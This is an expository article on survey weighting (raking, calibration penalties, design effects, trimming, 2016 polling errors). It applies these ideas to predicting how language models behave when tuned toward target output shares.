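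The tables settle down, but some of the factors by which raking multiplies rows and columns grow without bound while others shrink towards zero. In a three-by-three example from Baradat and Ventre, the factors after 80 steps ranged from less than a trillionth to more than a trillion. The tables can also approach their limits slowly. *Limit points of the iterative scaling procedure* (2012) gives a four-by-four example in which a cell heading for zero still contains 0.31 after 1,000 iterations, in a table with a total of 17.

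### A test for incompatible targets

An analyst can find out in advance which of the three outcomes to expect. The test looks for a set of age groups and a set of education groups that have no respondents in common. Since nobody belongs to both sets, their weighted shares can't add up to more than 100%. If their targets do, no solution exists. In the example, the two sets are old people and people without a degree:

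- 1/3 + 1/3 is less than 1, so raking converges fast.
- 1/2 + 1/2 equals 1, so raking converges slowly and empties the cell of people in neither set.
- 2/3 + 2/3 is more than 1, so raking alternates.

A sum above 1 clearly rules out a solution. Brossard and Leuridan credit Bacharach with the harder part of the theorem, that some reweighting meets both margins if no such pair of sets has targets that add up to more than 1.

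That guarantee covers only two margins. With three, the targets can be infeasible even if every pair passes the test. Suppose the raters include old people, people without a degree and people in rural areas, but no rater belongs to more than one of these groups. If each group has a target of 40%, any two targets add up to 80%, but all three add up to 120%.

Large tables have too many sets of groups to check one at a time. *Inferring Dynamic Networks from Marginals with Iterative Proportional Fitting* by Chang, Koehler and colleagues (2024) describes a faster check that treats the table as a network of pipes. Each age group's target share flows to the education groups through pipes that exist only where the sample has respondents, and each education group can take in no more than its own target. Raking converges if the whole population gets through. When the targets are two thirds old and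 two thirds without a degree, old people can flow only to the degree holders, who have room for one third of the population. The young third can flow to those without a degree, so only two thirds of the population gets through. The same calculation also identifies a set of groups that causes the blockage.

Chang and colleagues used the test on mobile phone data from Richmond, Virginia. They wanted to estimate how many people went from each of 1,098 neighborhoods to each of 9,917 places in a given hour. Only 8% of the cells in their starting table were occupied, and raking failed for three of the 48 hours they tried. The usual remedy is to put a tiny number in every empty cell, which would have created more than 10 million new links between neighborhoods and places. For one of the failed hours, they found that filling two cells was enough. They also warn that filling every cell can create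 impossible groups of people, such as drivers under 16.

### What pollsters do about conflicts

Most pollsters try to avoid conflicts before they start raking. Battaglia and colleagues repeat warnings from a 1978 paper by Oh and Scheuren against imposing too many margins, defining categories that contain a very small percentage of the sample, and imposing contradictory targets. They add that raking may be slow if a category has less than 1% of the sample or if the sample starts far from its targets, and that it tends to be slower with many margins or many categories per margin. They suggest setting a maximum number of iterations, such as 75, so that raking stops even if it will never converge.

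The standard fix is to merge small categories. Battaglia and colleagues treat any category under about 2% of the sample or the population as a candidate for merging. A national survey might keep a separate Hispanic category in California but merge it with another category in Vermont, where the sample is too small. Merging replaces two targets with their sum. The weighted sample then has the right number of people in the merged category, but the two original groups may not match their own targets. The drug use survey made many such merges, so it missed more targets (105) than it formally gave up (71).

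If a conflict remains, the order in which the margins are adjusted determines which ones meet their targets. Adjusting the most important margin last makes little difference when the targets are compatible, because the other margins are then off only by a rounding error. In the two-thirds example, adjusting a margin last brings it 33 percentage points closer to its target. *weightflow* (2026), a weighting package for the programming language R, warns users when margins are inconsistent or raking has not converged.

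### Penalties instead of exact targets

The sum of two penalties that INSEE sometimes minimizes is a form of penalized calibration, also known as ridge calibration. With squared penalties for missing the targets, the analyst minimizes

distance from the base weights + sum over targets of c × (weighted share − target)²

where each target has its own cost c. A target with a cost of zero has no influence, while one with an infinite cost must hold exactly, as *Calibration and partial calibration on principal components* (2014) explains. This makes it possible to keep the weights within fixed limits. *Rejoinder* (2011) describes a method by Rao and Singh that loosens some of the targets bit by bit until weights within the limits exist. Slud and Morris (2022), in *Methodology and Theory for Design-Based Calibration of Low-Response Household Surveys*, mention another attraction, which is that soft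 targets let an analyst include more characteristics.

The two-thirds example shows what the costs do. Suppose they are large enough that the distance from the base weights hardly matters. Young people with a degree then get no weight, because they count towards neither target. If x is the share of old people, the share without a degree is 1 − x, and the analyst minimizes

c₁(x − 2/3)² + c₂(1/3 − x)²

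The solution is x = (2c₁ + c₂) ÷ [3(c₁ + c₂)]. Equal penalties give one half to each group, so both fall short by 17 percentage points. If the penalty for missing the age target is four times as large, old people get 0.6 and people without a degree get 0.4. The shortfalls are then 7 and 27 points, in inverse proportion to c₁ and c₂. Whoever sets the penalties therefore decides how far each group falls short. *Relaxed calibration of survey weights* (Longford, 2024) openly calls the corresponding parameters priorities.

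Baradat and Ventre replace both margin constraints with equal penalties based on KL divergence. As the penalties grow stronger, the solution approaches the geometric mean of the two tables between which raking alternates. In the example, that mean is √(1/3 × 2/3), or 0.47, for each of the two remaining groups, and rescaling to a total of 1 makes each group one half.

The shape of the penalty matters as well as its size. A squared penalty penalizes large misses disproportionately, so it spreads the error over many targets. If the penalty is the absolute size of the miss, the total shortfall in the example is one third however the two groups divide it, and penalizing misses on age even slightly more gives old people their full two thirds. Williams and Savitsky compared the two penalties on the drug use survey, with the same limits on the weights as in the published version. They counted a target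 as missed if the weighted total differed from the census figure by more than 1,000 people.

| Weights | Targets missed, of 267 | Missed by more than 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 105 | 69 |
| Squared penalties | 142 | 57 |
| Absolute penalties | 53 | 34 |

Absolute penalties did better on both counts. But both penalized versions missed one of the four overall race targets by more than 5%. The published weights met all four because the survey's statisticians had prioritized the overall totals over the finer ones.

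### Predictions for tuned models

A developer who tunes a model to several shares at once can face the same conflicts. Suppose a model writes short biographies. Half are about men who are not engineers, a quarter about women who are not engineers, a quarter about male engineers, and one in 10,000 about a woman engineer. The developer wants two thirds of the biographies to be about women and two thirds to be about engineers. These numbers match the two-thirds example, except that the cell that was empty there now holds one biography in 10,000.

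Based on survey weighting, we should expect training on one target after another to make the shares swing back and forth, with the latest target the closest to being met. If each training stage made the smallest change that met its own target, the stages would be raking steps. After two stages for each target, women engineers would be only 0.9% of the biographies, and the latest stage, on engineers, would have pushed the share of women down to 33%. Because there are a few women engineers to begin with, the swings would eventually die out. But getting within four percentage points of both targets would take about a dozen stages, and a developer who ran only two or three would just see the shares reverse each time.

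Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) ran the nearest test in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on several objectives in turn, using Direct Preference Optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse responses. Some objectives conflicted and others were compatible, and they measured all of them after every stage. Later training partly undid earlier preferences in some cases, left them stable in others, and sometimes strengthened them. The outcome depended on how the objectives were related, the strength of the training signal, and the order of the stages.

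This fits the theory, in which a raking step disturbs an earlier margin only if the two features are associated. If women and men were equally likely to be engineers in the model's biographies, changing the share of engineers would not change the share of women. But Bhandari and colleagues trained on each objective only once, and their objectives were preferences between responses rather than population shares. No published experiment appears to have moved a model repeatedly between incompatible population targets, so the predicted swings remain untested.

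A developer can instead train on all the targets together with a penalty for missing them, as in the relaxed objective that Smith and colleagues offer. Training then settles down, but the resulting compromise hides any conflict between the targets. If a model produces 49% women and 49% engineers, its targets might be incompatible, or it might just need a stronger penalty or more training. Raising the penalty can separate these explanations. If the overlapping cell were empty and both penalties were set to 1, the best solution would miss each target by 34 percentage points. The miss would fall to 18 points at a penalty of 10 and 17 at 100, then stay there. With compatible targets, it would keep shrinking towards zero. Williams and Savitsky track their control totals over a range of penalties for this purpose, and the totals that no weights can reach show up as flat lines.

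The last prediction concerns models that give every possible output some probability. These models have no empty cells, so an exponential tilt can exactly meet any two margins with positive targets. In the biography example, the conflict between the targets leads to an extreme tilt. It raises women engineers from 0.01% to 33.4% of the outputs, multiplying their probability by about 3,300, and cuts biographies of men who are not engineers from 50% to 0.03%. A third of the outputs are now a kind of text that the model almost never produced before, with whatever peculiarities those few texts had.

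*Scalable Maximum Entropy Population Synthesis via Persistent Contrastive Divergence* (2026) uses this difference to build artificial populations. It fits an exponential model to the target shares and draws new people from that model, so it can generate combinations of characteristics that no respondent had. The drawback is that the targets and the form of the model, rather than observed people, determine how common those combinations are.

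Contradictory targets cannot be met even when all the probabilities are positive. If 20% of biographies should be about women and 30% about women engineers, no model can meet both targets. Smith and colleagues' condition on their targets rules out such cases. As with very rare "no" answers, a sample of 1,000 biographies will usually include no women engineers, so a developer who has to find the tilt from that sample will have none to weight.

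## Extreme weights and the loss of effective sample size

Weights that meet every target may still count a few respondents so heavily that the estimate depends on who those respondents happen to be. In the four-cell example, the raked weights range from 0.30 to 3.68, and the 100 raters provide about as much information as 51 equally weighted raters.

### Kish's approximation

A design effect is the variance of an estimate divided by the variance it would have in a simple random sample of the same size. Kalton, Brick and Lê explain in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design* that clustering, stratification and unequal weights all contribute to it. The statistician Leslie Kish gave a simple approximation for the part that comes from the weights.

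Suppose n respondents give independent answers y that all have the same variance σ², and treat the weights w as fixed numbers. The weighted mean is the sum of wy divided by the sum of w, so its variance is

σ² × (sum of w²) ÷ (sum of w)²

With equal weights, the variance is σ²/n. Dividing the first by the second gives

design effect = n × (sum of w²) ÷ (sum of w)² = (mean of w²) ÷ (mean of w)²

The mean of w² equals the variance of the weights plus the square of their mean. The design effect is therefore 1 + cv², where cv is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted respondents who would give the same variance:

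effective size = n ÷ design effect = (sum of w)² ÷ (sum of w²)

| Group | Raters | Weight | Sum of w | Sum of w² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, degree | 40 | 0.30 | 11.8 | 3.5 |
| Young, no degree | 20 | 1.41 | 28.2 | 39.7 |
| Old, degree | 30 | 0.77 | 23.2 | 17.9 |
| Old, no degree | 10 | 3.68 | 36.8 | 135.6 |
| Total | 100 | | 100 | 196.7 |

The design effect is 1.97 and the effective sample size is 10,000/196.7, or about 51. Margins of error are 40% wider than with equal weights. The ten old raters without a degree account for 69% of the sum of squared weights.

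Changing the calibration method would not help much. The linear method minimizes the sum of squared weights, so no other weights that meet both targets can have a smaller design effect. Yet the linear method raises the effective sample size to only 55. Most of the loss comes from the distance between the sample and the targets.

### The 2016 Daybreak poll

In October 2016, Nate Cohn reported in The New York Times that one 19-year-old black man in Illinois was distorting national polling averages (quoted in Gelman, 2016, *Mister P can solve problems with survey weighting*). The man was on the panel of the Daybreak poll, run by the University of Southern California (USC) and the Los Angeles Times, which generally had Donald Trump ahead of Hillary Clinton in the presidential race while some other national polls had Trump more than ten points behind. He supported Trump, and in some releases of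 the poll he had up to 30 times the weight of the average respondent. He alone was enough to put Trump's support among black voters into double digits.

The poll had about 3,000 respondents, so one man's weight of 30 made him 1% of the weighted sample. The target for non-Hispanic black voters, the group he belonged to, was 12.8%, so he made up about 8% of the group's total weight. If everyone else had equal weights, his weight alone would cut the effective sample size from 3,000 to about 2,340. The group's result jumped in the weeks he took part and fell back in the others.

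Meijer (2016), in *Weighting the Daybreak Poll*, describes the choices that made such a weight possible. The pollsters raked the sample to five margins: race and ethnicity, education by sex, age by sex, income by household size, and vote in the 2012 election. One age group, men aged 18 to 21, was very narrow, with a target of 3.52%. No margin had a target specifically for young black men. The respondent's weight was the product of one factor for each margin, and moderate factors can multiply to a very large weight. For example, four factors of 2.34 give a weight of about 30.

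The fifth margin, past vote, probably added little to his weight, because the target for people too young to vote in 2012 was just the sum of the targets for men and women aged 18 to 21. But the Los Angeles Times' *No, one 19-year-old Trump supporter probably isn’t distorting the polling averages* (2016) reports that when the newspaper removed that margin, the poll's result generally shifted by one to two percentage points, and a Trump lead became a Clinton lead in three of the 14 weeks. The young man's own effect on the national figure was often less than a point. The panel also included another heavily weighted young black man, who supported Clinton.

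The pollsters chose not to cap the weights. Meijer expected this to increase standard errors but reduce bias, and the weighting program, which ran automatically every night, was faster and more stable without a cap. Arie Kapteyn, who directed the USC center behind the poll, defended the decision in comments that Gelman reproduces. He argued that capping might have left young people and African Americans below their true shares, and that the published confidence intervals already widened whenever someone with a large weight took part.

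Gelman was not satisfied, because a wide interval can explain a sudden jump but not a lean towards Trump week after week, which Cohn had also complained about. Gelman also rejected Kapteyn's claim that the weighted estimate was unbiased. Weights that correct for known chances of selection can give an unbiased estimate if everyone replies, but not necessarily when many people don't.

The final poll had Trump three points ahead, but Clinton won the popular vote by two. USC Dornsife, which ran the poll, later found that the sample had too many rural voters, which the weights did not adjust for. Correcting for this changed the final estimate to a one-point Clinton lead. The heavy weight made the poll noisier, especially for black voters, but it explains little of the five-point miss.

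### Trimming and bounded weights

Trimming replaces extreme weights with less extreme ones. In the version Battaglia and colleagues describe, the analyst chooses limits L and U, raises any weight below L to L, and lowers any weight above U to U. This makes the estimate less variable but brings back some of the bias that the weights had removed.

Suppose 30% of young raters with a degree find a response helpful, along with 50% of young raters without one, 60% of old raters with a degree and 80% of old raters without one. The unweighted estimate is 48%, and the raked estimate is 61%. Capping the weights at 3 reduces the influence of the ten old raters without a degree and lowers the estimate to 59.6%.

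If 61% is the true figure, trimming introduces a bias of 1.4 percentage points. It also raises the effective sample size from 51 to 57, which lowers the standard error from 6.8 points to 6.5. The root mean squared error, which combines bias and variance, falls from 6.8 to 6.6, so trimming helps slightly. With 10,000 raters in the same proportions, the standard error before trimming would be only 0.7 points, but trimming would still introduce a bias of 1.4 points and so raise the root mean squared error from 0.7 to 1.5. The best cap therefore depends on the sample size.

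Trimming also undoes part of the raking. After the cap, young people make up 42.9% of the weighted sample instead of 40%, and degree holders make up 37.6% instead of 35%. Si and Zhou (2019), in *Bayes-raking*, warn that this imbalance can increase bias, so analysts rake trimmed weights again. But raking restores the margins by raising the largest weights, which in the example brings the capped weight back up to 3.58. Each further round of capping and raking removes less than a sixth of the weight's remaining excess over 3.

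Battaglia and colleagues therefore trim during the raking, so that the final weights stay within the limits and still meet the targets. Arletti, Tanturri and Paccagnella (2025) note in *Making Online Polls More Accurate* that anesrake, an R program for raking, has trimming built in. The bounded methods that INSEE uses and Barratt and colleagues' approach instead impose the limits from the start. With no weight above 3, Barratt and colleagues' approach meets both margins exactly, the effective sample size is 55, and the estimate is 61% again.

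The estimate recovers fully because age and education have separate effects in these figures. Being young lowers the share by 30 points at either level of education, and having a degree lowers it by 20 points at either age, so any weights that meet both margins give the same estimate. If old raters without a degree had an opinion that these two effects didn't predict, the estimate would depend on their share of the weighted sample, which the bound cuts from 36.8% to 30%.

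A bound can also be too tight. In this example, no set of weights meets both targets if the maximum weight is below 2.5. At exactly 2.5, the 40 young raters with a degree get a weight of zero. An analyst who needs a tighter bound has to relax the targets. Barratt and colleagues allow a target to be a range, such as 45% to 55% women instead of exactly 50%.

### When weighting makes an estimate more precise

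Kish's approximation assumes the weights are unrelated to the answers. Suppose instead that every old rater finds a response helpful and no young rater does. The raked estimate is then 60% in every sample, because raking sets the share of old raters to 60%. Without weights, the estimate would vary with the number of old raters who happened to reply. Weighting removes this noise, but Kish's formula still gives a design effect of 1.97.

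Little and Vartivarian (2005), in *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?*, worked out when this benefit outweighs the cost of unequal weights. They considered a survey that divides people into groups and weights each group by the inverse of its response rate. The result depends on whether the groups differ in how often people respond, in how they answer, or in both. The last two columns below show the root mean squared error of a mean whose true value is about 26, in simulations with ten groups, 400 people sampled and a response rate of 52%.

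| Groups differ in response rate | Groups differ in answers | Effect of weighting on bias | Effect on variance | Error without weights | Error with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | No | None | Almost none | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Strongly | No | None | Raises it | 1.07 | 1.66 |
| Little | Strongly | Almost none | Lowers it | 1.15 | 0.82 |
| Strongly | Strongly | Lowers it | Lowers it | 7.02 | 1.06 |

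Kish's approximation predicts an error of 1.61 for the weighted estimate in the second row, which is about right, and 1.41 in the last row, which is a third too high. Weighting on a characteristic does the most harm when the characteristic strongly predicts who responds but is unrelated to the answers, because the weights become uneven without removing any bias. Little and Vartivarian conclude that analysts should mainly look for characteristics that predict the answers. Nguyen and Zhang, who studied Norwegian surveys of work and living conditions, likewise found that a stronger association with the answers always helps, while the strongest possible association with nonresponse may not.

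According to *A design effect measure for calibration weighting in single-stage samples*, Kish acknowledged that his measure could misstate the effect of weighting. In the Daybreak poll, race and past vote predicted voting well, so his measure probably overstated the loss of precision in the national result. That is little reassurance about the figure for black voters, because one man still accounted for about 8% of the weighted group.

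### Gelman's case for modeling

Trimming adjusts the most extreme weights after raking. Gelman (2007), in *Struggles with Survey Weighting and Regression Modeling*, objects to the whole procedure and calls survey weighting "a mess". Analysts have to decide which characteristics and combinations to match, which categories to merge and where to trim, with little more than vague advice. As he adjusted a 1988 election poll for more characteristics and combinations, the weights became more variable.

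His alternative is multilevel regression and poststratification, or MRP, which his blog post calls "Mister P". A regression model estimates the average answer in every group, and the analyst then combines these averages using each group's share of the population. The regression lets small groups borrow information from others, so the estimate for a group with one respondent doesn't rest on that person alone. In the simplest version of the model, this is approximately the same as giving each respondent the weight

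weight ≈ s × (post-stratification weight) + (1 − s) × 1

s = (m/σ²) ÷ (m/σ² + 1/τ²)

where m is the number of respondents in the group, σ² is the variance of answers within groups, and τ² is the variance of the true averages between groups. Suppose σ² is 0.25, τ² is 0.01 and the post-stratification weight is 30. If the group has one respondent, s is 0.04 and the weight shrinks to 2.1. If it has 100 respondents, s is 0.8 and the weight is 24. Unlike a fixed cap, the model shrinks a weight less when there are more people behind it.

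The drawback is that the weights change from question to question, because τ² does. An analyst needs one model for health and another for opinions on schools, whereas a conventional survey comes with a single column of weights for every question. The results can also be hard to trust. In one New York survey, the share of adults in good or excellent health rose by 3.4 percentage points between 1999 and 2001 according to weighted averages, but by 6.6 points according to a regression that controlled for the weighting variables. Gelman found the weighted figure more believable and wrote that there was not yet a practical solution.

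*Bayesian hierarchical weighting adjustment and survey inference* (Si, Trangucci and colleagues, 2017) describes a New York survey in which eight characteristics formed 48,000 groups, but there were only 2,002 respondents. Raking produced some weights so extreme that the analysts had to trim them. The paper instead proposes a model that shrinks the effects of characteristics and combinations that don't help to predict the answers. In the paper's simulations, the model outperformed conventional weighting.

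MRP would have reduced the influence of the young man in Illinois. But Gelman concedes that its answer will still be wrong if a sample has too many Trump supporters within each demographic group, and weighting has the same problem.

### The cost of raising a rare feature

A developer who uses a model's original outputs to learn about a tuned version of it loses precision in the same way. This happens when solving for the tilt from a sample and when training on weighted samples of the outputs.

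Suppose a share b of the original outputs has some feature, and the target is t. Outputs with the feature need a weight of t/b, and the others need (1 − t)/(1 − b). The average weight is 1, so the design effect is the average squared weight:

b × (t/b)² + (1 − b) × ((1 − t)/(1 − b))² = t²/b + (1 − t)²/(1 − b)

Rearranged, the design effect is 1 + (t − b)² ÷ [b(1 − b)], where b is the feature's original share and t is its target share. The excess over 1 grows with the square of the gap between them, and the same gap adds more when the feature is rare. A rise of 20 percentage points has a design effect of 1.16 if it starts from 50% and 5.04 if it starts from 1%.

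| Original share | Target | Weight on outputs with the feature | Design effect | What 10,000 outputs are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 1.4 | 1.16 | 8,621 |
| 5% | 30% | 6 | 2.32 | 4,318 |
| 10% | 50% | 5 | 2.78 | 3,600 |
| 1% | 2% | 2 | 1.01 | 9,900 |
| 1% | 10% | 10 | 1.82 | 5,500 |
| 1% | 50% | 50 | 25.25 | 396 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 500 | 250.25 | 40 |

The second row is the model that starts at 95% yes and has to reach 70%, described by its share of noes, which rises from 5% to 30%. Doubling a 1% share barely reduces the effective sample size, so a rare feature causes a large loss only if the developer wants it to become common. In that case, the effective size is roughly the number of outputs with the feature divided by t², the square of the target share. Among 10,000 outputs, about 100 have a feature with a 1% share. If the target is 50%, the approximation gives 100/0.5² = 400,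 close to the exact figure of 396.

Little and Vartivarian's qualification applies here too. Weighting fixes the targeted feature's share at exactly t, so that share has no noise. The loss of effective sample size affects estimates of features the developer didn't target, such as the tone or length of the responses. If the target is 50%, the 100 outputs that have the targeted feature carry half the weight in any such estimate.

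### A limit set by the KL divergence

For targets on several features at once, there is a general limit that depends only on how far the tuned model has moved. Let q be the original distribution, p the tuned one, and w(x) = p(x)/q(x) the weight of output x. The average of w under q is 1, so the design effect is again the average of w²:

E_q[w²] = sum of q(x) × (p(x)/q(x))² = sum of p(x) × (p(x)/q(x)) = E_p[w]

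Now write w as exp(log w). The exponential function curves upwards, so by Jensen's inequality its average is at least the exponential of the average:

E_p[exp(log w)] ≥ exp(E_p[log w]) = exp(KL(p || q))

The last step is the definition of the KL divergence. Since the effective size divided by n is one over the design effect,

effective size ÷ n ≤ exp(−KL(p || q))

The raked table in the four-cell example has a divergence of 0.37 from the sample, so the 100 raters can have an effective sample size of at most 69. The actual figure is 51. Moving a feature from 1% to 50% takes a divergence of 1.61, which limits the effective sample size to 20% of the number sampled, and the actual figure is 4%. When a tuned model has a divergence of 5 from the original model, the original's outputs keep at most 0.7% of their value as evidence about the tuned model. At a divergence of 10, it takes at least 22,000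 outputs from the original to equal one from the tuned model.

The limit is only an upper bound, so a small divergence does not guarantee a large effective size. For example, raising a feature's frequency from one output in a million to 1% takes a divergence of 0.08, which caps the effective size at 92% of n. But the design effect is 101, so the actual effective size is 1% of n. A KL penalty can therefore keep a tuned model close to the original on average while a few outputs get very large weights.

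### Predictions for training

Survey weighting predicts that rare groups will be the hardest to raise to a substantial share. The difficulty depends mostly on how often the original model produces the group, and the developer's target shares are a poor guide to it. In the earlier example, women engineers had to rise from 0.01% of the biographies to 33.4%. The design effect for them is about 1,100, so a sample of 1,000 biographies would have an effective sample size of about one.

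A second prediction is that a few outputs will dominate the gradient, the direction in which each training step moves the model's parameters. Suppose a developer trains on weighted batches of 100 outputs to raise a feature from 1% to 50%. A typical batch has one output with the feature, and its weight of 50 is half of the total. The model learns from that output's wording and mistakes as well as from the feature. In 37% of batches, no output has the feature, so the model learns nothing from that step about what such outputs should look like. A few people can also dominate when human raters are weighted. In the four-cell example, ten people have 37% of the influence on what the model learns, and an unusual opinion held by two or three of them could change its behavior.

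Developers might respond by clipping the weights, which is the same as trimming. As in survey weighting, they would then miss part of the target. If the weight of 50 is capped at 10, the feature's share of the weighted outputs is 0.01 × 10 ÷ (0.01 × 10 + 0.5), or 17% instead of 50%. The effective size rises from 4% of n to 29%, so training would look smoother, but it would be based on the wrong share. Raking again can't fix this. With a single feature that outputs either have or lack, a 50% target requires an average weight of 50 on the outputs that have it, so the target can't be met under any lower cap.

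These predictions are strongest when all the outputs come from the original model, but a developer can also draw new ones from a partly tuned model. Going from 1% to 10% has a design effect of 1.82, and going from 10% to 50% has one of 2.78, while going directly from 1% to 50% has one of 25.25. Working in stages therefore requires far fewer outputs, provided that each stage reproduces its tilt accurately, because any error in the first stage becomes part of the starting point for the second.

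### Noise during training and noise in the finished model

Survey weights stay with the data, so every estimate from the 100 raters is only as precise as one from about 51 equally weighted raters. A trained model's outputs have no such weights, so each counts once. If training succeeds and half of the outputs have the feature, 1,000 independent outputs give an estimate of that share with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. The training data's design effect of 25 does not reduce the precision of this estimate.

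Noise from training can remain as a fixed error in the model. In an earlier example, a third of the original model's noes were rude. Suppose a developer trains on a sample that includes only nine noes. The share of rude ones among the nine has a standard error of 16 percentage points, so the model could easily learn to make a sixth or half of its noes rude. Drawing a million outputs from the finished model would measure that learned share precisely but wouldn't bring it closer to a third. To see how much of the result is due to chance, the developer would have to repeat the training with new samples and compare the finished models.

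## What polling experience shows about bias that weighting leaves behind

A larger sample reduces the noise that extreme weights cause, but it cannot correct for differences between the people who answer a survey and the people who don't. Weighting corrects for only some of these differences.

### When weighting removes bias

Post-stratification removes bias if, within each weighted group, the people who answer resemble the people who don't. Ben-Michael, Feller and Hartman (2023) state this assumption formally in *Multilevel Calibration Weighting for Survey Data*. In every group, the respondents' average answer must equal the whole group's average, apart from chance.

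The error when this fails is easy to work out. In a group with response rate r, let A be the average among those who answer and M the average among those who don't. The group's true average is rA + (1 − r)M, so the respondents' average is off by

A − [rA + (1 − r)M] = (1 − r) × (A − M)

The error in the weighted estimate is the average of this quantity across groups, weighted by each group's share of the population. Suppose the response rate is 3%, as in Pew's August survey, and that in every group 40% of respondents do volunteer work, compared with 20% of nonrespondents. The estimate is then 19.4 percentage points too high, even if the weights match every group's share of the population exactly.

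Raking matches only the margins, so its estimates can also be biased when combinations of characteristics are in the wrong proportions. The example below adapts one from *kpop* (Hartman, Hazlett and Sterbenz, 2021), changing the sample shares so that both margins match the population exactly.

| Group | Share of population | Share of sample | Support for a policy | Post-stratification weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
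| Women with a degree | 25% | 37.5% | 80% | 0.67 |
| Women without a degree | 25% | 12.5% | 20% | 2 |
| Men with a degree | 25% | 12.5% | 20% | 2 |
| Men without a degree | 25% | 37.5% | 20% | 0.67 |

Half of the sample are women and half have a degree, as in the population, so raking leaves every weight at 1. The estimate is 0.375 × 80% + 0.625 × 20% = 42.5%, but true support is 35%. Post-stratification on all four combinations of gender and degree status gives the correct 35%.

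The error is the interaction between sex and education multiplied by the excess share of women with a degree in the sample. A degree raises support by 60 points among women and not at all among men, so the interaction is 60 points. Women with a degree are 12.5 points too common, which gives the whole error of 7.5 points. Raking therefore works if the effect of each characteristic on the answer doesn't depend on the other, as with age and education in the trimming example. It also works if each group's response rate is the product of one factor for sex and one for education, because the sample then has the population's odds ratio, which raking preserves.

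Bias from an unmeasured characteristic is harder to remove, and no choice of combinations of measured characteristics removes it fully. Hartman and colleagues give the example of interest in politics, which predicts both people's opinions and whether they answer political surveys, but is missing from many sources of population figures.

### The missing education weights of 2016

The University of New Hampshire's final poll before the 2016 US presidential election had Hillary Clinton 11 points ahead in the state. She won it by 0.4 points. The poll was weighted by age, gender and region. When its director added education to the weighting, the poll showed a tie.

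Kennedy, Blumenthal and colleagues report in *An Evaluation of 2016 Election Polls in the United States* that college graduates were more likely than other people both to answer surveys and to support Clinton. Yet only 18% of the final polls in Michigan weighted on education, compared with 52% of national polls. A Michigan State University poll had Clinton 17 points ahead in the state, and weighting on education would have cut her lead to 10. She lost Michigan by 0.2 points, so more than half of the poll's error had other causes. Timing was probably one of them, since most of the interviews took place before mid-October and voters who decided late favored Trump.

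Before 2016, leaving education out of the weighting did little harm. In 2012, Barack Obama did best among the most and the least educated voters, so the polls' surplus of people with postgraduate degrees could make up for their shortage of people with little education. In 2016, support for Clinton rose steadily with education, and the same surplus biased the polls toward her. A pollster can omit a characteristic for years without visible error, until its relation to people's answers changes.

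Pew Research Center (2020) later advised readers to judge a poll by its weighted sample, because raw samples almost always have too many graduates. But weighting on education did not guarantee accuracy. Among five online opt-in pollsters, Kennedy and colleagues found that the three who weighted on education did about as well as the two who didn't. Weighting can also move a sample towards the wrong target. Before weighting, CNN's 2016 Florida poll had the margin between the candidates almost exactly right. Weighting and likely-voter modeling then raised black voters from 10% to 14% of the sample, which made the poll less accurate, though it would probably have helped in a year of higher Democratic turnout.

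### Education, race and region together

A poll can have the right share of graduates and the right share of white voters but still have too few white voters without a degree. Ben-Michael et al. and Hartman et al. both attribute part of the 2016 polling error to this shortage, particularly in the Midwest, where polls missed a shift in opinion among these voters.

Ben-Michael and colleagues used a Pew poll of 2,062 people from October 2016 as the sample and a post-election survey of 44,909 people as the population. Eight characteristics formed 12,347 combinations. The combinations with any poll respondents covered less than a quarter of the population, so the researchers could not post-stratify on all eight characteristics at once.

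Their method, multilevel calibration, meets the single margins exactly and the combinations approximately. It finds the weights that minimize

sum over k ≥ 2 of (1/λₖ) × (squared errors in k-way combinations) + sum of (weight − average weight)²

subject to exact margins and no negative weights. This is penalized calibration with the soft targets reserved for combinations. If every λ is very large, the combinations hardly count and the method reduces to raking with squared distance. As the λs approach zero, it approaches post-stratification, provided that every group has respondents. In the four-group example, the margins force women with a degree and men without one to have the same weighted share, x, and the estimate is 20% + 60% × x. Lowering λ moves x from 37.5% towards 25%, and the estimate from 42.5% towards 35%.

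On the Pew poll, Ben-Michael and colleagues chose a λ that achieved 95% of the possible improvement in balancing the combinations. This gave an effective sample size of 1,099, compared with 1,431 for raking. They also used the national poll to estimate each state's Republican vote share, and found that balancing combinations of up to six characteristics gave less bias than raking.

They then added a regression model that predicts the answers in each group and corrects for the imbalance the weights leave. The remaining bias comes from each group's imbalance multiplied by the model's error for that group, so it is small if either the weighting or the model is good. Even so, the estimates were somewhat too low for Republicans in most states. The late swing to Trump, which an October poll could not capture, may explain part of this.

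Hartman and colleagues avoid having to list the combinations at all. Their method, kernel balancing, measures how alike two people are. For characteristics that fall into categories,

similarity = exp(−2 × number of characteristics on which they differ ÷ b)

where b controls how quickly similarity falls. With b equal to 1, two people have a similarity of 1 if they match on everything, 0.14 if they differ on one characteristic and 0.02 if they differ on two. The method looks for weights that make the average similarity to each respondent the same in the sample as in the population. In the four-group example, the average similarity to a woman with a degree is 0.42 in the sample and 0.32 in the population. Only the post-stratification weights equalize all four averages. With many characteristics an exact match is usually impossible, so the method concentrates on the patterns that could cause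 the most bias.

Hartman and colleagues tested this on nearly the same 2016 data, with a target of a 2.48-point Clinton lead. Matching demographic margins without education gave a lead of 6.49 points, and adding education brought it to 3.04. Matching all the available margins gave 4.31, so more margins did not always help. Kernel balancing gave 2.50, but its 95% confidence interval ran from −2.4 to 7.4, too wide to show that it beats adding education. The test also favored weighting, because a model predicted each Pew respondent's vote from the recorded characteristics, so the predictions could not reflect any unmeasured difference between people who answered and people who didn't.

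### How much bias remained in Pew's opt-in samples

Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018), in *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, measured the bias that remains after weighting samples of people who chose to join a survey panel or complete a survey they came across online. Pew collected more than 30,000 of these opt-in interviews from three vendors in June and July 2016 and compared the results with 24 benchmarks from high-quality federal surveys, on subjects such as voting, volunteering, technology and personal finances.

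The researchers drew random subsamples of 2,000 to 8,000 interviews. They weighted each subsample on demographics alone (age, sex, education, race and ethnicity, and region), and then on demographics plus party, ideology, voter registration and whether people identified as evangelical Christians. They repeated this process 1,000 times.

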